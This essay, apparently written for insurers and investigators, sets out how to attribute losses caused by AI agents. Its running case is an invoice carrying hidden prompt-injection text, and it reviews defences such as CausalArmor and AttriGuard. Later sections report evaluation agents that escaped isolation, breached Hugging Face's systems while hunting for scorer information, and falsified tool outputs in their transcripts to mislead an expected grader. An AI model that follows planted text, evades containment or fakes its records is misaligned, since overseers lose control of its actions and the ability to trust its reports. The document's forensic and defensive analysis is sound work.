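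This single-author preprint tests the formulas on constructed examples, not on deployed agents. Mahale planned an experiment on a live system but couldn't get access to one. The example proves that these errors can occur, but the 52 out of 60 figure doesn't measure how often experts would disagree about real losses.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Engineers often try to remove randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most probable token. They may also fix the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Neither setting guarantees that a new run will exactly reproduce the original.

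In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported the results of giving a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

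The differences between runs come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

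The model's answer to the wholesaler could therefore depend on how busy the provider's server was at 09:14. A seed can't prevent this, because it controls the random choice and not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test, the change raised processing time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running models. A company that runs its own model can use such a mode, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to offer it. A rerun may also fail to reproduce the original answer on a different graphics processor or software version.

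Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to a hosted model with the same input and seed, at a temperature of 1, and none gave the same answer as before. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four calls is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed, but the difference fits the explanation above.

An agent could explain itself in 80 different ways and still pay the same account every time. Even when the wording varies, an expert can compare how often the agent pays with and without a document, as long as both sets of runs use the same model and setup. The expert should first repeat the original conditions to see how much the results vary and, under Mahale's rule, should not report an effect smaller than that variation.

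### Retired models, changed data and unsafe tools

Providers withdraw old models, usually to move customers to newer ones. If the provider has withdrawn the wholesaler's model before the dispute reaches an expert, the wholesaler can no longer run it, and even a complete trace isn't enough to run the agent again without it. The provider may still have a copy, but the wholesaler would need the provider's cooperation or a court order to use it.

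Running the case on the provider's newer model is a poor substitute for running it on the original model. Shah's tool treats a change of model as a separate intervention, so an expert who removes the hidden text and also changes the model has changed two things. If the new model calls the supplier, the reason may be better training rather than the removal of the text. Testing the new model with the original invoice as well would show whether it is vulnerable to the text, but the result would still be evidence about a different model.

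An open-weight model, whose developer publishes its numerical parameters, is easier to preserve because the deployer can keep a copy. With a hosted model, the safest course is to run the tests soon after discovering the loss, include many runs with nothing changed, and save every result. A later expert can criticise the design of those tests but may be unable to repeat them.

Outside data causes a similar problem. If a supplier's database entry has changed since the payment, an agent that reads the live database receives different facts, and any change in its behaviour may be unrelated to the hidden text. The investigator can give the agent the saved result instead. But a changed agent may ask for something the original never requested, such as another page on the supplier's website, and no saved answer will exist. In a small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 calls in repeated runs had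 already diverged from the original.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids rerunning whole tasks partly for this reason. It changes the context at one decision point and examines the effect there. This takes less computation and is easier to interpret, but it can miss a mistake that the agent would have corrected two steps later.

Some tools are too dangerous to run again. A replay that sends the payment call to the real bank could lose another $240,000. Mahale asks developers to label each tool according to what happens if it runs twice. Reading a database changes nothing, and setting a limit to $25,000 twice has the same effect as setting it once. The operator can undo some actions, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to reverse. The replay system should block tools whose actions can't be undone and record each blocked call.

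The usual alternative to running the agent against the real bank is to simulate the bank. This is enough if the only question is whether the agent requests the payment, because the run can stop at the request. If the agent's later behaviour matters, the simulation has to return the errors, delays and confirmations that the real bank would have sent, and the expert has to justify each one.

### What a company has to record beforehand

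Mahale turns these conditions into 12 requirements, R1 to R12, arranged in levels that each include the ones below. The lowest, L0, consists of the technical documentation and logs that the EU's AI Act will require, in as much detail as the provider chooses. It supports general monitoring but not the tests above. At L1, an investigator can reconstruct a run. At L2, the investigator can replay it with one change, and at L3 the result should withstand criticism from an opponent.

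| Level | Requirement: what to record or do | What it makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1: run identifier, order of steps, and which earlier output each step used | Putting the run back in order | Small |
| L1 | R2: type of each step | Choosing a suitable intervention | Small |
| L1 | R3: inputs and outputs, or their hashes with the text still retrievable | Replacing one item and checking the rest | Grows with the volume of data |
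| L1 | R4: a versioned rule for judging the outcome, without an AI model | Scoring all reruns in the same way | Small |
| L2 | R5: a key that reproduces each random number whatever the context | Fixing the later randomness | Free at design time, impossible afterwards |
| L2 | R6: the probabilities from which the model sampled | Matching the original and changed runs closely | The highest |
| L2 | R7: model, software and hardware versions, and whether batch size affects results | Separating the agent's behaviour from the server's | Small |
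| L2 | R8: whether each tool is safe to run again | Avoiding a second loss | Small |
| L2 | R9: the outside data that tools read, and when | Giving the rerun the same facts | Grows with the volume of data |
| L3 | R10: keep the trace as long as the technical documentation | Having evidence when a dispute comes late | A policy decision |
| L3 | R11: one company responsible for the whole trace, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds each part | Reassembling a run across companies | Needs other companies' agreement |
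| L3 | R12: the direction of each effect, and how often a calculated share had no valid value | Checking an expert's percentages | Small |

R5 and R6 deal with a problem that the four-step chain avoids. When a changed document alters a language model's probabilities, the same random number may select a different token. Suppose the original and new probabilities differ by 18% on a standard measure of distance. The best matching method picks the same token 82% of the time, but it needs the full probabilities from the original run. In Mahale's simulations, reusing only the random number picked the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, and it did worst with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of that size, storing the full probabilities for 1,000 tokens of output would take 200 megabytes, at two bytes per probability.

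R12 guards against misleading percentages. In one of Mahale's examples, a step has a total effect of 0.30, made up of a mediated effect of 0.40 and a direct effect of −0.10. An expert who divides the mediated effect by the total would report that 133% of the step's influence passed through later steps. Mahale would treat that share as undefined and require the expert to report how often shares were undefined.

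Mahale believes most monitoring products already reach L1. That seems optimistic, because R3 requires the text that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. No provider has tried to meet the full list of requirements, and the costs are Mahale's estimates. Mahale claims only that a record meeting the full list would make attribution possible, which is a lower standard than accuracy.

The wholesaler could meet R1 to R4, R8 and R9 through its own scaffolding. With a hosted model, it could meet R5 and R6 only if the provider supplied the data, but it probably wouldn't need them for most claims. Comparing how often the agent pays with and without a suspect document requires the original input, a working copy of the model and enough reruns, but not the original random numbers. The wholesaler would do better to spend its storage budget on the texts and outside data that R3 and R9 cover.

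## Telling model error, misuse, configuration error, prompt injection and business failure apart

An investigator who has the wholesaler's records and a working copy of its agent still has to decide what to test. Each of the five explanations for the payment depends on a different set of conditions, and an explanation is wrong if any of its conditions is false.

| Explanation | Conditions | Supporting records | Refuting finding | Often confused with |
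|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The input held adequate instructions and information and no hostile text, and the model still made the wrong request | Assembled input; model output; reruns that repeat the mistake on clean input | A rule or fact never reached the model, or other software altered a correct request | Configuration error |
| Misuse | A person used the agent for a forbidden purpose or outside its authorised scope, and the agent acted on that request | User's message and identity; rules on permitted use | The request was within the rules, or the agent does the same without it | Model error, if the request was merely unclear |
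| Configuration error | Someone who built or deployed the agent chose a wrong setting, permission, prompt or connection, and the right one would have prevented the loss | Settings history; approved configuration; limit checks | The setting was right, or the loss recurs with the right setting | Model error |
| Prompt injection | Text from an untrusted source reached the model, and the model treated it as an instruction | Original document; assembled input; reruns with and without the text | The text never reached the model, or the agent does the same without it | Model error |
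| Ordinary business failure | A competent person in the agent's place would probably have suffered the same loss | Past handling of similar cases; written procedures; the document as a person sees it | Staff usually catch such cases | Prompt injection, if the document is fraudulent |

Instructions are adequate if a competent person could understand and follow them. Without that standard, a provider could answer every complaint by pointing out that a better prompt would have prevented the mistake, and no loss would count as model error.

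Suppose the agent does the same thing when the suspected part of its input is removed. As with the two fires, this rules out that part as the explanation only if nothing else in the input would have been enough by itself to cause the action.

It can be hard to separate prompt injection from ordinary deception. The hidden line in the wholesaler's invoice contained a false statement but no command. It is probably still best treated as an instruction, because its only purpose was to switch off the call-back rule and the fraudster had hidden it from human readers. But an insurer could argue that the agent accepted a lie, as a clerk might, and a policy that covers only "malicious instructions" would leave room for that argument.

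### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and they expect one incident to involve several of them. In their example, a prompt injection makes an agent send private information to a stranger. Weak input filtering is a system factor, and the web page containing the malicious text is a contextual factor. For EchoLeak, they suggest that Copilot may also have made a cognitive error, by either failing to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or identifying them and complying anyway.

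Cognitive error is therefore a much broader category than model error. An agent that follows hidden text has made a cognitive error under Ezell and colleagues' framework, but not a model error as defined here, because the input was hostile. They regard cognitive errors as the causes closest to the incident and trace them back to system and contextual factors, so finding one doesn't settle who was responsible.

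Configuration errors fall into more than one of Ezell and colleagues' categories. A badly written system prompt is a system factor, while giving an agent more tools than it needs is a contextual factor. The wholesaler's approval limit could be either, because it is part of the scaffolding but specific to one deployment. Ezell and colleagues accept that the distinction can be unclear and advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. An insurer has less freedom to choose, because the category may decide who bears the loss.

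The framework has no heading for misuse. It covers conflicts between the user's instructions and the system prompt, and training data that could enable misuse, but not the user's purpose or whether a person would have suffered the same loss. A crime insurer needs to know both, although engineers trying to prevent the next incident often don't.

### Why model error needs its own evidence

Several of these explanations can apply to the same payment because they concern different things. A configuration error is a choice somebody made before the run, misuse depends on a person's purpose, and a prompt injection comes from a document. Companies also install several safeguards, so a loss often requires more than one failure. Ordinary business failure can accompany any of the others, because identifying it involves comparing the agent with a person and doesn't depend on how the agent went wrong.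 Model error and prompt injection are the only two that can't both explain a single decision, since model error requires an input without hostile text. How joint causes affect cover depends on the policy's wording and the rules on concurrent causes.

Investigators can't establish model error just by ruling out the other four explanations, because the five don't cover every possibility. A loss can occur without any mistake by the model if, for example, a database returns an outdated record, a telephone tool reports a call that never took place, or another company's agent gives a wrong answer.

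An investigator may also rule out an explanation only because the relevant record is missing. If nobody kept the text of the invoice, no test can reveal an injection, and the provider would get the blame for the wholesaler's poor record-keeping. Courts are wary of such reasoning by elimination, as *The Popi M* shows.

A finding of model error should therefore rest on its own evidence. The investigator needs an input that contained the rule and the relevant facts, the model's own output with the wrong request and, ideally, reruns that repeat the mistake. Reruns may not help with rare errors. If a model skips the call-back on one clean invoice in 200, 50 reruns have a 78% chance of showing no error. The original input and output can still prove the error if the record is complete.

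### Checking the settings and the request

The easiest tests don't require running the agent. To check for configuration error, the investigator compares each setting in force at the time of the loss with the approved configuration, such as a signed design document, a change request or the installer's contract. In the wholesaler's case, the approved limit was $25,000, but the log shows $250,000. If the company never approved a configuration in writing, the investigator has to judge what a competent deployer would have chosen, which is much easier to dispute.

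A difference between an agent's settings and company policy doesn't prove that the setting caused the loss. An agent may have had permission to read the payroll, against company policy, without opening it. The investigator should correct each wrong setting in a rerun to see whether the loss still occurs.

To identify misuse, the investigator compares the request with the company's rules on who may use the agent and for what. The agent's technical permissions are a poor guide, because employees can often do things they aren't allowed to do. Established practice matters as well as written policy. If managers have told staff for months to skip call-backs at the end of each quarter, an employee who passes that instruction to the agent is arguably acting within their authority, even if the staff handbook requires call-backs.

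### Running the bare model

If no setting explains a mistake, the fault may lie in the model or in the software around it. To find out which, the investigator can send an input to the same version of the model without that software and read the tool call it returns. Nothing executes the call, so there is no risk of a second payment.

The investigator first reruns the model several times on the exact recorded input. If every run produces a request to pay the old account but the bank received an order for the new one, the scaffolding probably changed the request. If the model produces a request to pay the new account, the investigator assembles a second input by hand, with the complete system prompt, the full text of the documents and correct descriptions of the tools.

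Suppose the scaffolding had shortened the system prompt to save space and dropped the call-back rule. The model would make the mistake with the recorded input but not with the second one, which contains the rule, and the firm that wrote the scaffolding would be responsible. If the model makes the mistake with both inputs, and neither contains hostile text, the error is probably the model's own. As in any other replay, the investigator needs to run each input many times.

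A hosted model may not be bare, because the provider can add instructions or filters that a customer can't remove. Some failures also occur only with the scaffolding in place. For example, an agent might retry a failed telephone call five times and then pay.

The bare-model test may not affect whether the loss is covered, since a policy will often cover the agent as a whole. It matters more if the insurer wants to recover its money from the provider, or if the policy excludes failures of the upstream model, as Trout and colleagues recommend.

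### Finding the passage behind an output

To test for prompt injection, an investigator replays the agent's run many times with and without the suspect text. It is easy to see which text to replace in a one-page invoice, but if the agent read 200 passages before acting, the investigator first needs a way to find the suspect one.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method for this kind of forensic work. The method divides the input into groups of passages and scores each group by how much it raises the probability of the model's output. The score can be a Shapley value, which Shah also uses for the steps of a run. The method then keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until each remaining group is a single passage.

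The researchers tested the method with the model Llama 3.1 8B on long documents into which they had inserted a malicious instruction five times. Across three collections of documents, 94% to 98% of the passages the method picked were malicious, and it found 77% to 84% of the malicious passages. Each trace took between 6 and 11 minutes.

When the researchers removed one passage at a time instead, only 17% to 21% of the passages they picked were malicious, because the remaining copies of the instruction still produced the same answer. Asking the model to cite its sources did little better, at 21% to 25%, and malicious text can also mislead the model about what to cite. However, giving the model each passage alone was almost exactly as accurate as TracLLM on these tests and took about five seconds. TracLLM should have a larger advantage when two passages produce the output only in combination.

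TracLLM ranks passages by influence and returns a fixed number of them, so it would return passages even from an input with nothing malicious in it. A genuine purchase order may influence a payment more than anything else in the input. The main tests concerned wrong answers and summaries, so an adjuster can't assume the same accuracy for tool calls.

### Measuring influence on a tool call

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply the removal method to tool calls while the agent is running. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, their system measures how strongly the action depends on the user's request and on each untrusted text. For a text X, an action Y and the complete input C, the score is

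Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

The system divides each score by the length of the action. If an untrusted text scores higher than the user's request, the system strips instructions from that text, masks the agent's later reasoning and has the agent decide again.

Suppose the probability of the wholesaler's payment call is 0.5 with the complete input, 0.4 without the employee's request and 0.0005 without the invoice. If we use natural logarithms and ignore the length, which is the same for both, the request scores log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 and the invoice scores log(0.5/0.0005) = 6.9, so the system would intervene.

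But a genuine invoice with new bank details would probably get a similar score, because the new account number appears nowhere else in the input. CausalArmor treats each tool result as a single text, which is too coarse for this purpose. An investigator would need to remove only the hidden line from the invoice.

CausalArmor works well as a defence. Kim and colleagues tested it on DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker can follow the conversation and adapt to it. The share of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro that succeeded fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

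It is weaker as evidence. Kim and colleagues warn that malicious influence may be spread across several texts, so that none has a high score. Hosted models often don't provide the necessary probabilities either, so the system calculates them with a smaller model. That may be good enough to trigger a precaution, but a court would want to know why one model's probabilities should explain another model's payment. Removal can also create an input unlike anything the agent would normally receive. Mahale refuses to remove whole steps from a run for a similar reason.

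*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites untrusted text instead of removing it. When the agent proposes a tool call, the system runs the agent again with the same request and earlier actions, but with a weakened version of every outside text. Data formatted like a command becomes ordinary sentences, and "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report. If the second run doesn't produce an equivalent tool call, the system blocks the original call.

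This approach suits invoices better, because the account number remains in the rewritten text. In the AgentDojo benchmark, four standard types of attack all failed against AttriGuard on each of four models. He et al. then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 test cases, and it succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. Three other defences on the Gemini model failed in 29.5% to 82.0% of cases. In every successful attack on AttriGuard, the attacker's goal could pass for a reasonable part of the user's task.

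AttriGuard can also block legitimate actions, so a blocked call does not prove that an injection occurred. On travel tasks, some of which needed as many as 18 tool calls, Llama's success rate without any attack fell by roughly 20% because the two runs sometimes differed for reasons unrelated to injection.

He and colleagues also exclude cases in which the user lets an outside document fully determine what the agent does. An agent instructed to pay whatever an invoice demands would be one such case, because the user asked it to follow the document. The wholesaler's agent is in a better position because, under the call-back rule, an invoice alone isn't enough to change the account.

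CausalArmor and AttriGuard run while a user waits, so each makes only a quick comparison. An investigator has weeks, and can run each version 50 times and report a rate. If the wholesaler had been using either system, the logged result for the disputed payment would still be useful evidence from the time of the loss.

### What a competent clerk would have done

To test for ordinary business failure, the investigator asks what would have happened if a competent clerk had done the agent's job and everything else, including the wrong approval limit, had stayed the same. Correcting the limit too would mix the effect of that change with the effect of using an agent.

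The clerk would have had the same purchase order, supplier records, call-back rule and backlog, but would not have seen the hidden line in the invoice. Competent clerks also make mistakes, so the standard shouldn't be a fraud specialist with plenty of time.

The best evidence is how the wholesaler's staff handled similar invoices before the company bought the agent. If the files show that staff called back on 36 of 40 earlier requests to change a supplier's bank details, a clerk would probably have called. If they called back on only 10, the written rule would be weak evidence of what a clerk would have done.

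A company without such files could put the false invoice in a batch of genuine ones and give the batch to several clerks from another firm who don't know about the fraud. The clerks may still be more careful than usual because they know somebody is watching, so the insurer should treat a good result with some caution. Opinions from the wholesaler's own staff after the loss are even less reliable, since almost everyone believes they would have made the call.

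### The disputed payment

Suppose an expert reruns the wholesaler's agent with the original model version, system prompt, employee's message and purchase order, but with a simulated bank. The first set of runs keeps the hidden text in the invoice. The second replaces it with a harmless sentence of the same length. The third keeps the hidden text but corrects the approval limit. The results below are invented.

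| Hidden text | Approval limit | Payments sent without approval | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | $250,000 | 46 of 50 | 81–97% |
| Replaced | $250,000 | 0 of 50 | 0–7% |
| Present | $25,000 | 0 of 50 | 0–7% |

A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count, and it remains reliable when the count is near zero or the total. The first two intervals are far apart, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

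The results also easily meet the civil standard of proof. Even if the true payment rates were 81% with the hidden text and 7% without it, at least (81 − 7) / 81, or about 91%, of the payments made with the text would not have happened without it. The expert can therefore testify that, if the rebuilt agent behaves like the original, the hidden text was very probably a but-for cause of the original payment.

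The interval for the third set matters less because the $25,000 limit is a fixed rule. The scaffolding will hold a $240,000 payment every time unless the software has a fault, so the runs mainly confirm that the software enforces the limit.

Prompt injection and configuration error therefore both have strong support. Model error has little, since the agent never paid a clean invoice without calling back. The provider may still share the blame, because a model that follows planted text in 92% of runs may be unusually easy to manipulate. If competing models resisted the same invoice, the insurer might have a case against the provider, but it would concern the model's resistance to attack.

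Misuse also looks unlikely. The employee asked for speed, which the rules allowed, and the agent never paid in the second set of runs, which included the same message. The message may still have made the agent more susceptible to the hidden text. To find out, the expert would need another 50 runs with the hidden text and a neutral request. If the agent paid much less often in those runs, the message would count as a contributing cause, but asking for speed still wouldn't be misuse.

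The runs don't show whether a manager would have prevented the loss. With the correct limit, the payment would have needed a manager's approval. The manager would have seen a familiar supplier, the expected amount and a matching purchase order, and the only warning might have been an account number that differed from the one on file. If the manager would have approved the payment anyway, the wrong limit made no difference to the loss.

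A clerk might also have paid the false invoice. A clerk with a long queue could have missed the new account number, or paid after reaching only voicemail, as the chief executive of SJ Computers did. Even a clerk who followed the rule could have called the phone number on the invoice and reached the fraudster.

The agent could have made the same mistake. In the second set of runs, it asked to make a call, but the telephone was simulated, so the runs can't show whether the call would have exposed the fraud. The expert should check which number the agent tried to dial. If it used the number in the supplier database, the genuine supplier would probably have denied changing banks. If it used the number on the invoice, the call might not have prevented the loss, and the case that the hidden text caused the loss would be much weaker.

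The reruns also can't show who wrote the hidden text or who changed the limit. To find that out, the insurer needs the email headers, the settings history and perhaps the installer's correspondence.

### Harder cases

Suppose the system prompt told the agent to confirm changed bank details "where appropriate", and the agent decided a call wasn't appropriate. The investigator could show the prompt and a clean invoice to ten experienced clerks. If all ten would have called, the instruction was adequate and the agent's decision was a model error. If only five would have, the prompt was inadequate and its author made a configuration error. Rerunning the agent with a clearer prompt can't replace this test, because clearer wording usually helps even when the original was good enough.

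A loss is harder to classify when it follows an ambiguous request from an employee, such as "Sort out the supplier invoices by tonight". If most clerks would have understood the request as the agent did, the loss is probably an ordinary business failure. Otherwise it is a model error, particularly if the agent could have asked what the employee meant. It isn't misuse, because the employee asked for nothing forbidden, or a configuration error, because the request isn't a setting that anyone chose.

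In another version of the case, the limit was correct and a manager approved the payment after two seconds without reading it. Careless approval is not one of the five explanations. If the approval screen left out the account number, or the company sent one manager 300 requests a day, the approval process was badly configured. If the screen was clear and the workload reasonable, the investigator has to ask whether a competent manager would have noticed the change of account. A prompt injection would still be a cause in each situation, because the agent wouldn't have requested the payment without it.

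If the manager approved each of the last 400 requests within three seconds, the company's approval step was not a working control. That history would matter greatly to an insurer that had accepted human approval as a safeguard.

Suppose the provider updates the model without telling anyone, and the next day the agent pays a fraudster whose invoice contains no hidden text. The investigator runs both versions on that invoice. If the old version calls back in all 50 runs and the new one in only 31 of 50, the update made the mistake much more likely. This is a model error, because the instructions hadn't changed and a person could still follow them.

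The wholesaler may have contributed by choosing a model name that always points to the provider's latest version rather than a fixed one. Whether that was a configuration error depends on what the wholesaler had approved and what the provider offered. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the investigator can use older traces to compare how often the agent called back before and after the update. That comparison is weaker, because the invoices will also have differed.

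In the last case, an employee adds hidden text to a genuine supplier's invoice so that the agent pays the employee's own account. This is both prompt injection and misuse. It is prompt injection because the text reached the model through an invoice, which the agent should treat as untrusted whoever wrote it, and misuse because the employee used the agent for a forbidden purpose. Using only one label would hide either the employee's theft or a weakness that an outsider could also exploit.

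Rerunning the agent can't distinguish between these two explanations, because the hidden text has the same effect whoever wrote it. The investigator has to find out who had access to the file between its arrival and the payment. An original copy from the supplier would show whether the invoice contained the hidden text when it was sent, and the bank's records would show who opened the receiving account.

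## What published investigations could establish

An expert on the wholesaler's payment has to explain one run. In August 2026, two groups of investigators published findings on an incident involving about 1,200 runs, and they had far more records than an insurance adjuster is likely to get.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet and from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and then a way to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they gained unauthorised access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

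OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gave a separate account of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. The three took no payment from OpenAI, though it gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

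Matching records from two companies first connected the agents to the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their own tests. A day later, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match is good evidence because each company made its records without knowing about the other's, and because it doesn't depend on anything the agents wrote about themselves.

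OpenAI also lists earlier warnings. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. The responders took the store offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

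An insurer would read those entries closely, because coverage under some policies depends on when the insured first knew of circumstances that might lead to a claim. The insurer could argue that OpenAI first knew on 27 June rather than 20 July. OpenAI could answer that the earlier alerts concerned its own systems and that nothing had yet happened to Hugging Face.

### How the investigators counted the agents

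OpenAI held nearly all the records of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues couldn't search its systems directly, but they could ask for data. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the package store, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

The first batches contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the batches covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied all 1,196 runs from the period that mentioned the board's location. This time the investigators could attribute 99 of 100 random messages to an agent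 in the set.

They conclude that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. That claim is slightly too strong for a sample of 100, since a Wilson interval runs from about 95% to nearly 100%. But the test is excellent, and an adjuster could copy it. If the wholesaler handed over a selection of traces, the insurer could pick 100 payments at random from the bank's records and ask for the trace behind each.

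The figure of about 1,200 participating agents matches the number of runs the later search returned. The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on an AI model's judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and flagged any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly in support of the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. An agent that joined briefly therefore counts the same as one that coordinated dozens of others.

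The investigators also had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of each run. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. This precision is ample for a multi-day attack, but the wholesaler's whole run took 14 seconds, so the same method couldn't put its steps in order.

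### What the reasoning suggested about motive

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label each agent's apparent reasons for joining. The analysts could assign several reasons to the same agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the software that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
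| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators hadn't had time to check these labels closely, but from them and other evidence they concluded that the attack was primarily a search for clues about the scorer rather than for answers to copy.

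OpenAI gives a different motive, saying the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions. Fortune (2026) also reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The independent account seems better supported, since many agents already believed their task had no solution. But the two aims overlap, and an insurer would probably treat both as an attempt to cheat on a test.

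The transcripts are more convincing about what the agents knew. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Reasoning traces can leave out what influenced a model, but this statement is hard to explain unless the agent knew about the limit. The investigators found many similar statements.

Investigators could also compare the agents' beliefs with the real set-up. The agents worked out early how to generate the secret code that proved success. They didn't submit it, because they had read a research paper about the test and expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have passed without accessing Hugging Face.

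OpenAI based its account of the underlying cause partly on task counts. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also experimented after the incident, and found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the system prompt and scaffolding of its commercial products. This is the closest either report comes to a counterfactual replay. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and they may have involved a different model, because by 25 July it had stopped all use of the internal research model behind most of the attack.

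Several of the five explanations for the wholesaler's loss would also fit this incident. The agents had clear instructions to use only one specified weakness, which points to model error. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and let supposedly isolated agents share a package store, which points to configuration error. Some agents followed instructions in messages left by other agents, which resembles prompt injection, although no outside attacker wrote them. Misuse is the easiest explanation to reject, because nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

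### Transcripts that agents had altered

Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, many tried to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did. In one, the agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests like this one. They found no agent that had succeeded in editing earlier parts of its transcript, but couldn't rule it out.

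OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may be referring to different logs, or it may not count a false tool output if the log recorded that output accurately. Either way, a log can accurately record a tool's output even when that output is false about what the tool did, and a hash chain would not reveal the error. The wholesaler has better evidence, because its bank keeps a record of the payment that the agent can't alter.

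The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. Agents had administrator access to the package store by 19 July, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, so agents could in principle have edited or deleted messages first. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages, and because the agents had little reason to tamper with them.

### Limits that the investigators state

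Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, its safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to keep AI companies willing to invite outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions.

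More time and data changed the findings. The investigators learned that tool calls had been successfully falsified only on their third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

No human could have read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, though it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious change a deliberately innocent description. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have. A court would be uneasy about an expert who relied so heavily on a model closely related to the ones under investigation. An insurer should use a model from another provider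 and have a person check a random sample of its answers.

They also couldn't run the internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it prevented outsiders from repeating the disputed runs with one thing changed.

### Breaches discovered months later

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own past security tests. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's alert *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

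McKerchar points out in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the earliest of these breaches happened in April and that Anthropic found the activity by reading its own transcripts. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, according to *The State of AI*. They therefore could not have notified an insurer of a loss in April. By July their own server logs may have been gone, which would leave Anthropic's transcripts as the main evidence.

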